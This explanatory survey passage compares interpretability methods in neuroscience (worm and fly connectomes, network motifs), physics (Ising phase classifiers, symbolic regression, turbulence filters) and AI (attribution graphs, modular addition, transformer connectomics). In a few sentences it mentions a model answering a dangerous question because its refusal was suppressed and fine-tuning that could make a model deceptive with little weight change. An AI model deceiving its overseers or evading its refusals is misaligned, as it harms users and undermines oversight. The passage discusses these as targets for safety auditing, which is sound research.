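Neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and change how other neurons behave for seconds to hours. The worm has over 100 such neuropeptides, and an electron microscope can't show which neurons they reach. These neuropeptides can silence a connection that is physically present or strengthen a weak one.

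One set of connections can support opposite behaviours. A sensory neuron called ADL detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions, which are direct electrical links, encourage the worm to join other worms. The map shows both routes but not which one the worm will use.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how well the wiring predicts how signals spread. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, estimating from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits. The simulation's predictions had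 an $R^2$ below zero, meaning they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

The simulation also relied on simple assumptions about how neurons respond over time, which may explain part of the mismatch. But the agreement was still poor after the researchers fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their own measurements. It improved somewhat in mutant worms that lack one kind of signalling outside synapses, which suggests that chemical signals missing from the wiring diagram also contribute to the mismatch. Other researchers have since drafted a map of those signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. Forty years after the first wiring map, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the relation between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

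### Motion detection in the fruit fly

Fruit flies provide much better evidence for connectomics. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of the pathways that detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, all taken from the connectome. A connection's strength is its number of synapses times a scale factor shared by all connections between the same two cell types. Its sign comes from data on the chemicals that each cell type releases and detects. This leaves only 734 unknown parameters: the scale factors, and a time constant and resting voltage for each cell type.

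The researchers found these numbers by training the model. They showed film clips to its light receptors and adjusted the numbers until a second, small network could determine from the model's activity how things in the clips were moving. The small network received the activity at only one instant, so it couldn't detect motion on its own. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond to brightening and others to darkening, and experimenters had established the preference of 32 types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, where guessing would get about 16. The models also correctly identified the neuron types T4 and T5 as motion detectors, and predicted no direction preference in the neurons that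 provide their input.

Accurate predictions required both the measured wiring and training on the task. Models with the measured wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted responses to brightening and darkening well, but predicted responses to direction poorly. Trained models given only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons, made poor predictions.

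The wiring and the task together did not determine every neuron's response. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 versions it did the same, while in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%, so task performance barely distinguished the correct mechanism from the reversed one. Measuring T4c's preferred direction in real flies was enough to distinguish them, and selecting the versions that matched it also gave the correct preferences for two of the neuron types that inhibit T4c. Similarly, chemists use the measured spectrum of one pure substance to narrow the range of solutions for the others.

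The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to. Randi and colleagues examined the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, whereas most of the fly predictions concern which stimuli a cell type prefers. The fly's motion pathway is also very regular, with the same small circuit repeated across the eye, and the modellers already knew its function. The fly model omits electrical synapses and neuromodulation, which make the worm's responses much harder to predict from its wiring.

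The fly's wiring has also led to discoveries. *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, describes how researchers studying the fly's nerve cord predicted from the wiring alone that a group of eight neurons would influence the escape response. Experimenters then confirmed this by activating those neurons. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) made the more ambitious prediction that six cell types help the fly see shapes, and offered it for others to test.

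### Network motifs and null models

Some researchers look for small patterns that recur throughout a wiring diagram, without choosing a task first. An example is the feedforward loop, in which X connects to Y and both connect to Z. If Z requires both inputs to be active at once, it responds only to signals from X that last long enough for Y to pass them on.

Any large network contains many such loops by chance. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) therefore compared each network with randomised versions of itself. They made each version by repeatedly picking two connections, U→V and X→Y, and swapping their ends to get U→Y and X→V. After thousands of swaps, every neuron still has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before, but which neurons they link it to is random. When testing four-neuron patterns, they also kept the number of each three-neuron pattern the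 same as in the real network. They counted a pattern as a motif if fewer than 1% of the randomised networks contained it at least as often as the real network did.

The rule for making the randomised networks is the null model. It defines what "by chance" means, and the result is only as good as that definition. A common summary is

$$Z=\frac{N_{\text{real}}-N_{\text{rand}}}{\text{SD}}$$

where $N_{\text{rand}}$ is the average count in the randomised networks and SD is the standard deviation. In the worm, counting only connections with at least five synapses, Milo and colleagues found four motifs:

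| Pattern | Worm | Randomised networks | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Bi-fan (two neurons both connect to the same two others) | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| Bi-parallel (X connects to Y and Z, which both connect to W) | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |
| Feedforward loop with a tail (Z also connects to a fourth neuron, W) | 204 | 80 ± 20 | 6 |

They also found the first two in gene regulation networks, and suggested that motifs reflect a network's function, such as processing information.

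Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that the null model left out distance. Neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, and neighbours of the same neuron tend to be near each other, so clusters of connections form whether or not they do anything useful. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with a lower probability at greater distances. They counted three of the worm's four motifs: the feedforward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel. All three were significantly over-represented, although nothing had selected them for a function. Motif counts also depended on how a network grew. When new nodes were more likely to connect to well-connected ones, the feedforward loop was over-represented under one version of the rule and under-represented under another.

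Milo and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science*, and the argument about null models has continued. In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor, Brand and colleagues later criticised assumptions built into the standard methods. The objection about distance is strong, but it can be tested further because the distance between two nodes is the same in both directions. Three one-way connections can form a triangle in eight ways, six of them feedforward loops and two of them cycles. If only distance mattered, there should be about three feedforward loops for every cycle, and a very different ratio would need another explanation.

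### Circuits in image models

When Chris Olah and colleagues began studying circuits in 2020, they knew the sign and strength of every connection, which the worm researchers did not. One hidden unit they studied responds to cars, and its strongest inputs come from units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite the car unit in the upper part of its view and inhibit it in the lower part, while wheels do the reverse. One can read directly from the weights the rule that a car has windows above and wheels below.

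The weights could be interpreted because Olah and colleagues had already worked out, from pictures, what the input units respond to. Sharkey and colleagues use the term reverse engineering for this approach, in which researchers first divide a network into components and then look for the function of each. The approach fails if the components have no single function. In the next layer, for example, the network spread its information about cars over several units that mostly responded to dogs.

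### Attribution graphs in language models

Units with mixed functions are an even bigger problem in language models, so researchers draw circuits between features instead of units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An attribution graph is a wiring diagram for one answer to one prompt, such as the correct answer "Austin" to the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

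1. The researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the input to a block of hidden units and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few features. They do this once for the whole model.
2. They run the model on the prompt and replace the hidden units with these features. The replacement is imperfect, so they add error terms that make up the difference exactly. They also hold the attention pattern and the rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run.
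3. With those values fixed, the total input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a total input of 3. If the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and the path between them has a weight of 0.5, the edge has a strength of 2. The word "state" might supply another 0.6, and an error term the last 0.4.
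4. They remove the parts that contribute little to the answer, and group similar features by hand.
5. They test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it really does look up the state before the capital.

This method uses Olden and Jackson's idea of multiplying weights along a path, and makes it exact for one input by holding everything nonlinear fixed. The graph therefore does not explain whatever the researchers fixed. It can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, addressed this later in 2025 by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

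Error terms are a second gap, because they affect the computation but have no interpretation. Two teams could also draw different graphs of the same computation if transcoder features vary between training runs as much as sparse autoencoder features do. Graphs contain only active features, so if a model answers a dangerous question because something suppressed its usual refusal, the refusal features do not appear, even though their absence is what a safety researcher most needs to explain. Comparing the graph with one for a similar prompt that the model refuses would help. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

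### What complete weights solve

An AI researcher knows the sign and exact strength of every connection in a transformer, and there are no chemicals diffusing between its units, which should help a lot. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from partial knowledge of the wiring. Knowing only which units were connected was enough when connections were sparse. The median correlation between the reconstructed and true activity was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 if 80% did. With rough estimates of the connection strengths too, it was above 0.9 at every density. Transformers are densely connected, but researchers know the strengths exactly and can record the activity directly instead of reconstructing it.

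The other difficulties of interpreting the worm's wiring also apply to language models. The weights describe a range of possible circuits, as the worm's wiring does, because attention depends on the text. One part can also serve several behaviours. There are also far more connections to consider. Even GPT-2 Small, with 144 attention heads, has 9,504 pairs in which one head could pass information to a later one, and Llama 3.1 8B has over 500,000. Neuroscientists who tried their methods on a microprocessor found that knowing the complete wiring doesn't guarantee understanding, even of a machine that people designed.

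### Importing tools from network neuroscience

Network neuroscience uses graph statistics to describe how a whole brain is organised. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), written for a mechanistic interpretability workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes applying these statistics to transformers. It says researchers should be required to state in advance which parts are the nodes, how they turn positive and negative effects into edges, which prompts they use, which null model they compare with, and what behaviour the graph should predict. Otherwise, the paper argues, a result mainly reflects how they prepared the data.

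Information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so cycles are impossible and every triangle is a feedforward loop. A null model that ignored layer order would produce cycles, so the feedforward loop would tend to look like a motif in any transformer, including an untrained one. *A Path Already Walked* therefore requires randomised graphs that preserve layer order and connection density.

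The paper translates eight ideas into claims about transformers, each with a condition for failure:

| Idea | Claim to test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small world | Graphs combine tight clusters and short paths more than random ones, and their hubs help to predict behaviour | The structure is at chance level and hubs add nothing |
| Rich club | Highly connected parts favour one another and tend to be the important parts | There is no excess, or the overlap is random |
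| Modularity | Communities match known functions, such as copying | The match is at chance level |
| Communication | A mixture of routing rules predicts behaviour better than any single rule | One rule does as well |
| Motifs | Motif counts group fine-tuned models by behaviour | The groups disappear with a proper null model |
| Controllability | Parts that control theory selects are also good targets for steering | The two sets do not overlap |
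| Cost and efficiency | Trained models balance efficiency against depth of computation better than matched alternatives | Reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect |
| Changing states | The graph moves between recurring states as the text goes on | The states do not predict behaviour |

The paper reports no experiments on transformers. It rates the first two translations as the most direct, and suggests starting with a graph that has attention heads as nodes and the measured causal effects of patching as edges. Such a graph could be used to audit fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model. Fine-tuning could make a model deceptive while changing its weights very little, and the graph might reveal a change in routing that a comparison of weights would miss.

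A positive result could still mislead, because short paths between neurons don't necessarily mean that signals spread easily. The fly's brain is a small world, with short paths between almost any two neurons. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled the activity that this wiring would support and found small, independent groups of neurons, each with little effect on the rest.

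### A first test on attention heads

In November 2026 Li, Han and colleagues, in *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), came close to testing the claim about modularity. They measured how active each attention head was at every token of a varied sample of text, and linked heads whose activity rose and fell together. An algorithm then sorted the heads into communities by looking for high modularity. For a graph with $m$ edges, the basic version of this measure is

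$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of edges inside community $c$ and $d_c$ is the total number of edge ends attached to its nodes. The second term is the share of edges one would expect inside the community by chance. Two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges. Treating each triangle as a community gives $2\,(3/7-1/4)$, or about 0.36, while treating the whole graph as one community gives 0.

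Their first test used Llama 3.1 8B, in which groups of four heads share some of their weights. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell in the same community, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled heads within each layer. This shuffling controls for the tendency of heads in the same layer to be active together, so that tendency doesn't explain the modest gain of 11 points.

The second test used GPT-2 Small and a known circuit of 26 heads, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had used patching to sort these heads into seven roles. Li and colleagues scored how well the roles matched the communities, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The score was 0.37 to 0.41, depending on how they measured activity. It was 0.05 for a copy of the model with random weights, and about 0.17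 when they shuffled the roles among the 26 heads.

The claim meets the standard set by the workshop paper's table, but Artzy-Randrup and colleagues' objection applies almost unchanged. Heads with the same role in this circuit mostly sit in the same or neighbouring layers, and heads in the same layer tend to be active together. Communities that reflected only depth would therefore partly match the roles, and shuffling roles across all layers doesn't control for this. The random model's low score is evidence against a pure effect of architecture, but training could organise activity by depth without grouping heads by function. Shuffling roles only between heads at similar depths would be a fairer test, although with 26 heads it might have little statistical power.

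Li and colleagues also calculated from the weights how strongly each head could influence each later one, and compared this with how closely the two heads' activity was related. The correlation between the two measures was 0.075 in Llama and close to zero in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, although it reached 0.40 in Pythia's early layers. The strength of the connections between heads is therefore a poor predictor of which heads are active together, much as synapse counts were a poor predictor of the worm's behaviour. Some of the mismatch may arise because the measure of influence ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, and leaves out the blocks of hidden units, through which one head can affect another indirectly.

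## Recovering known physical laws from trained networks

Physicists often know in advance what they should find when they interpret a network. For example, a physicist who trains a network on planets simulated using the law of gravity can check whether an interpretation of the network recovers that law. Climate scientists build artificial data sets for the same purpose. People who interpret a worm's wiring or a language model's weights rarely have such a known answer, so they struggle to tell a correct interpretation from a merely plausible one.

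Recovering a known law means little if the researchers built that law into the network. Physics-informed training does this, usually by penalising outputs that violate a known equation. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, trained such networks on ten data points each for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator, and the networks predicted much better than ordinary ones. Physics-informed analysis instead starts with a network that learned from data alone, and uses physics to work out what it learned. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish verifying a concept researchers already have in mind from discovering a new one, and consider verification usually easier.

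### Order parameters in networks that classify phases

The Ising model is a simplified magnet, a grid of spins that each equal +1 or −1 and tend to agree with their neighbours. At low temperatures most spins point the same way. Above a critical temperature of about 2.27, in the model's units, they are disordered. Physicists tell the two phases apart by the magnetization, the average spin:

$$m=\frac1N\sum_i s_i$$

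Magnetization is an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and not in the other.

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a network with 100 hidden units to sort cold grids from hot ones, given only the spins. It classified 94% of 10 × 10 grids correctly, and accuracy rose to 99% on 40 × 40 grids. They then trained a network with just three hidden units and found that each unit's total became roughly a linear function of $m$. To show that magnetization was enough for the task, they also built a three-unit network by hand. Each of its units switches on when $m$ passes a small threshold, $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$:

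| Grid | $a_1$: on if $m>\epsilon$ | $a_2$: on if $m<-\epsilon$ | $a_3$: on if $m>-\epsilon$ | Cold score: $2a_1+a_2-a_3$ | Hot score: $-2a_1-2a_2+a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Disordered | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mostly down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The 100-unit network and the handmade one also worked on triangular grids, although the first had been trained only on square ones. Their estimates of the critical temperature there were 3.636 and 3.634, close to the exact value of 3.641. *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (2024) explains this using a linear classifier, whose weights align with the magnetization during training. The magnetization doesn't depend on which spins are neighbours. *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter* (2021) examined the weights of another three-unit network and found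 that it also computed the magnetization. In two of the units, all the weights had the same sign, so each unit added up the spins.

A unit that follows the magnetization might still be computing something else, because cold grids differ from hot ones in other ways. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, dealt with this by limiting what the network could compute. Their network applies one function to every small patch of the grid, averages the results, and classifies the grid from the average. If a patch is a single spin, then $s^2=1$, so any function of it reduces to a constant plus a multiple of $s$. The average can then carry no information except the magnetization. For a patch of two neighbouring spins, the general function is

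$$f(s_i,s_j)=c_0+c_1s_i+c_2s_j+c_3s_is_j$$

The new term, $s_is_j$, is 1 when the neighbours agree and −1 when they don't. Its average is the energy per spin, apart from the sign. With single spins, the network's error on new grids was 0.19, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With pairs, the error fell to about $10^{-7}$, and the output followed the energy rather than the magnetization.

So two networks trained on the same task relied on different quantities, and they can classify the same grid differently. If the left half of a grid points up and the right half points down, the magnetization is zero, so the first network should classify the grid as hot. Nearly all neighbours point the same way, so the second should classify it as cold. Knowing the physics of a task narrows down what a network might be computing but doesn't determine it. Wetzel and Scherzer's proof also covers only their restricted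 networks, since an unrestricted one could use either quantity or a mixture.

Wetzel and Scherzer then tried a harder case, a simplified relative of the theory that describes quarks. Each patch consists of 32 numbers, and they fitted the network's output with a polynomial of 561 terms. Four terms had coefficients with magnitudes between 7.2 and 7.5, far above the rest. They attributed the small differences among these four to fitting error, set them to the same magnitude and dropped the other terms, a rounding that is easier to justify when the answer is already known. The result was the formula for the Polyakov loop, the known order parameter.

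Carrasquilla and Melko studied a system with no order parameter, where the cold phase differs from the hot one both in local rules and in large-scale loops. Their network separated the coldest grids from the hottest with 100% accuracy. They then tested it on altered grids, some that broke the local rules and others that kept most of them but disrupted the loops. The tests showed that the network relied only on the local rules, so its perfect accuracy did not show that it had learned the large-scale structure. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) extends this research from simulations to experimental data from a quantum simulator.

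### Symbolic regression on a network's messages

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a dataset. A program combines variables, constants and operations at random, keeps the formulas that fit best, alters them, and repeats the process. The search becomes impractical with many variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem by first training a network and then searching for formulas for its parts.

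A graph network's structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. For every pair of particles, one part of the network computes a message, a list of up to 100 numbers. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and a second part turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. If the network has learned physics, the messages should correspond to forces. Fitting a formula to each part separately also shortens the search. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means checking 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately means checking two billion formulas.

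Nothing in this design stops the network from spreading a force over all 100 numbers. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added a sparsity penalty on the size of the messages, similar to the one in sparse coding, and compared it with simply allowing as many numbers as there are dimensions in space. They measured how well the true forces accounted for the strongest message components, where 1 is a perfect fit. The results for two-dimensional simulations were:

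| Force | 100 numbers, no penalty | 100 numbers, sparsity penalty | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.947 |

Without a constraint, the strongest message components did not represent a force. The penalty also failed for electric charges, and the two-number version works only if the physicist already knows how many numbers a force needs. Tan and colleagues later recovered the charge law by removing message components during training, which doesn't require knowing that number in advance.

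The formula search produces a list of candidates that become more accurate as they become more complex. To choose one, Cranmer and colleagues looked for the steepest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. Suppose formulas of complexity 3, 5, 9 and 13 have errors of 0.40, 0.38, 0.010 and 0.009. The drops per unit are about 0.03, 0.91 and 0.03, so the rule picks the third formula. For the springs, it picked a formula that, apart from rounding and a tiny constant, simplifies to

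$$(0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1-\frac1r\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between two particles in each direction and $r$ is the total distance. It is zero when $r$ is 1, the springs' resting length, as it should be. But it blends the horizontal and vertical forces, because the second part of the network can undo any such blend. Chemists have the same ambiguity when they separate mixed spectra. It does little harm here, since a physicist recognises the law in any blend.

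The researchers then tried a problem without a known answer. From a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, they predicted how much extra matter surrounds each halo. Only one message component carried information, and the search gave this estimate for halo $i$:

$$\text{estimate}_i=k_1+\frac{S_i}{k_2+k_3M_i}\quad\text{with}\quad S_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_j+k_4}{(k_5\,d_{ij})^{k_6}+k_7}$$

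Here $M$ is a halo's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between halos $i$ and $j$, and the $k$s are constants fitted to the data. The new formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. This comparison somewhat favors the new formula, because it has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three. A better test left out the densest fifth of the halos during training. On those halos, the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the new formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

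This result is ideal for physicists, who want to learn about the universe, but it should caution anyone trying to understand the network. The formula and the network gave clearly different predictions on the densest halos, so the formula no longer described the network there. A safety researcher who studied only the formula would have missed the network's largest errors.

Symbolic regression can also show that a network has not learned a law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that accurately predicted planetary orbits after being trained on them. When the researchers further trained it to predict forces and fitted formulas to its predictions, they got a different law of gravitation for each sample of data, and none was Newton's. As a control, they applied the same search to a model trained on the true state of each system and recovered the correct law. The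 failure therefore lay with the transformer rather than the search, a conclusion they could reach only because the correct law was already known.

### Filters in turbulence models

Simulations of oceans and weather use grids too coarse to show small eddies, so some researchers train networks to estimate how the eddies affect the larger flow. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022) studied such networks in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*. Each network had 11 layers, and every hidden layer except the first had 4,096 kernels, which are 5 × 5 tables of weights that the network slides across the flow. The team could not tell how the networks worked by looking directly at the weights.

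A Fourier transform rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves, and a kernel multiplies each wave by a fixed factor. For example, the one-dimensional kernel ¼, ½, ¼ leaves the flat pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 unchanged and turns the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. It is a low-pass filter, which keeps large structures and removes small ones. The kernel −¼, ½, −¼ does the reverse and is a high-pass filter. Subel and colleagues found that their networks' kernels were combinations of low-pass, high-pass and band-pass filters. Band-pass filters keep a middle range.

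They used this to explain which layer is best to retrain when adapting a network to a new flow. Engineers usually retrain a layer or two on a small amount of new data, in this case 200 samples instead of 2,000. Layer 2 was the best single layer to retrain in all three of the team's test cases, although the usual advice, which comes from research on photographs, is to retrain the last layers. The new flows differed from the old ones partly in their large structures, so the network needed new low-pass filters. Retraining layer 2 turned several nearly inactive kernels into such filters, but retraining layer 10 did not.

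The known physics here was the spectrum of each flow, from which the researchers could tell what kind of filter to expect. The explanation covers only the few kernels that changed most. Subel and colleagues thought the original network's size and nonlinear steps made it too hard, at present, to explain everything it had learned. *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning* (2025) found similar filters in models of ocean turbulence, and likewise concluded that labelling the filters does not fully explain how the network processes different scales.

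### Fourier components in modular addition

Seven months after Subel's preprint, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used Fourier analysis to produce one of the most complete results in AI safety interpretability. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. They used a 113-hour clock and trained the network on 30% of the possible sums. It first memorised these and did badly on the rest, then after about 10,000 passes through the training data became almost perfect on all the sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

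The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi ka/113$, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Its middle layers combine the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ into those of $a+b$, using identities from school trigonometry. Each possible answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

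Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would not be enough in practice, because at frequency 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At the other four frequencies, the wrong answer's cosines are −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five frequencies count equally, the cosines add up to 1.4 for the wrong answer and 5 for the right one.

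Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output severely worsened performance, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with short trigonometric formulas, and the error rose by only 3%.

The researchers' larger aim was to detect abrupt changes in AI systems before they happen. Using only the five frequencies, they found that the network built its trigonometric method gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its performance on new sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. This shows that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. Tracking these frequencies has a serious weakness as an early warning, because the researchers identified them from the finished network.

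Modular addition has since become a standard test problem, as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) notes. Later work showed the limits of the first analysis. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some transformers solve the same task with a different algorithm, which they named Pizza to distinguish it from the original Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings was enough to produce different circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical groups but called Fourier transforms "specific to the modular addition task". *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that even within modular arithmetic, some operations have no known exact algorithm to look for.

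### Citations between physics and AI safety

The turbulence and modular addition papers both use the Fourier transform. Subel and colleagues applied it to positions in space, and Nanda and colleagues applied it to the numbers from 0 to 112. It helps in both cases because shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency. A convolutional kernel adds up shifted copies of the flow, and modular addition shifts a number around a circle. It would be an overstatement to call the later paper a reinvention, because Fourier analysis is textbook mathematics and the two teams drew different kinds of conclusions from it.

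Nanda and colleagues cite none of the physics work on phase classifiers, symbolic regression or turbulence. The most useful result for them would have been Wetzel and Scherzer's finding that networks trained on the same task may rely on different quantities. It might have prompted an earlier search for alternative algorithms, but Zhong and colleagues found one within the year, so little time was lost.

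*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explained grokking with an effective theory and phase diagrams, which are standard tools in physics. The same team was the first to find that transformers learn circular representations of numbers when they master modular addition. It included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ziming Liu, who works at MIT and at an institute for AI and fundamental physics. Physics therefore entered this area of AI safety research mainly through physicists who moved into it. Other researchers use statistical physics to study the training process itself. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) combines the two test problems, training networks on both the Ising model and modular addition.

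Physicists, in turn, overlook interpretability work from AI safety research. In 2026, Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a language model's arithmetic but cited neither the modular addition papers nor any research on circuits.

AI researchers have adopted symbolic regression and credited the earlier work, though more for program synthesis than for safety research. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses Cranmer's search software to turn small transformers into readable programs, and cites the 2020 paper. Its transformers are modified so that attention can only copy a value from one position to another, and each small block of hidden units normally receives two numbers. In a standard transformer, superposition would mix the variables that a formula needs. Like the graph networks, these models are readable because the researchers constrained them before training. AI safety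 researchers mostly have to study models that others have already trained without such constraints, which is also why they have not used Wetzel and Scherzer's shrinking patches, a method that requires retraining the network at every patch size.

### Short formulas in language models

An obvious objection is that a force law fits on one line, and nobody expects an equation for English to be that short. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding laws of training but concede that the data networks learn from "have defied simple characterization". A formula for a whole language model would presumably have to be about as complicated as the model.

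Parts of a model may still have short formulas. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. They found that each model represents a number $a$ roughly as a helix, made of a line and four circles:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

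The models appear to add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, 27 sits at 0.7 of a turn and 35 at 0.5. They add up to 1.2 turns, which ends at the same place as 0.2, so the last digit of the sum is 2.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by activation patching. In GPT-J, one of the three models, patching in a number's real activation raised the score of the matching answer by 8.34. Patching in the helix formula's approximation of it raised the score by 7.21, and the best general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. The formula therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. For multiplying by 1.5, the formula did worse than the general-purpose summary (5.16 against 6.65), so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues argue that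 language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one algorithm.

Tan and colleagues replaced entire blocks of hidden units with formulas in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed each block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then fitted a formula to each of the 8 outputs. Replacing four of the 28 blocks made the model about 10% faster and raised its prediction error by about 10%. Nearly all of the added error came from the compression. The purpose was speed, though, and a formula in 32 abstract variables doesn't explain much to a reader.

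The clearest successes in language models concern arithmetic, where researchers could check the result against a formula they already knew. A researcher looking for deception has no such formula. When Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a small language model's sums of three-digit numbers, the correct formula, $x_0+x_1$, was among the candidates, but their selection rule ranked a longer one higher. The longer formula included small correction terms, which they attribute to systematic errors in the model. A physicist looking for the law would drop those terms, whereas a safety researcher would want to know whether they are real, because they may describe where the model goes wrong.

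## Computational mechanics and statistical physics in transformer research

Researchers can study what a network has to remember even without a formula for what it computes. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on chaotic systems, describes how much information about a process's past an observer needs to predict its future as well as possible. James Crutchfield and Karl Young set out the idea in a physics journal in 1989. Since 2024 a few researchers have applied computational mechanics to transformers, and others have applied statistical physics to how a network's loss (its prediction error) changes with its weights. Both groups cite the theories they use.

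### Causal states and belief states

Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. An observer who knows the causal state needs no other information about the past to predict what comes next. But the observer is usually unsure which state the process is in, and has only a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible states.

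Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It is a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The observer sees the tokens but not where in the cycle they began:

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next token is 1 |
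|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

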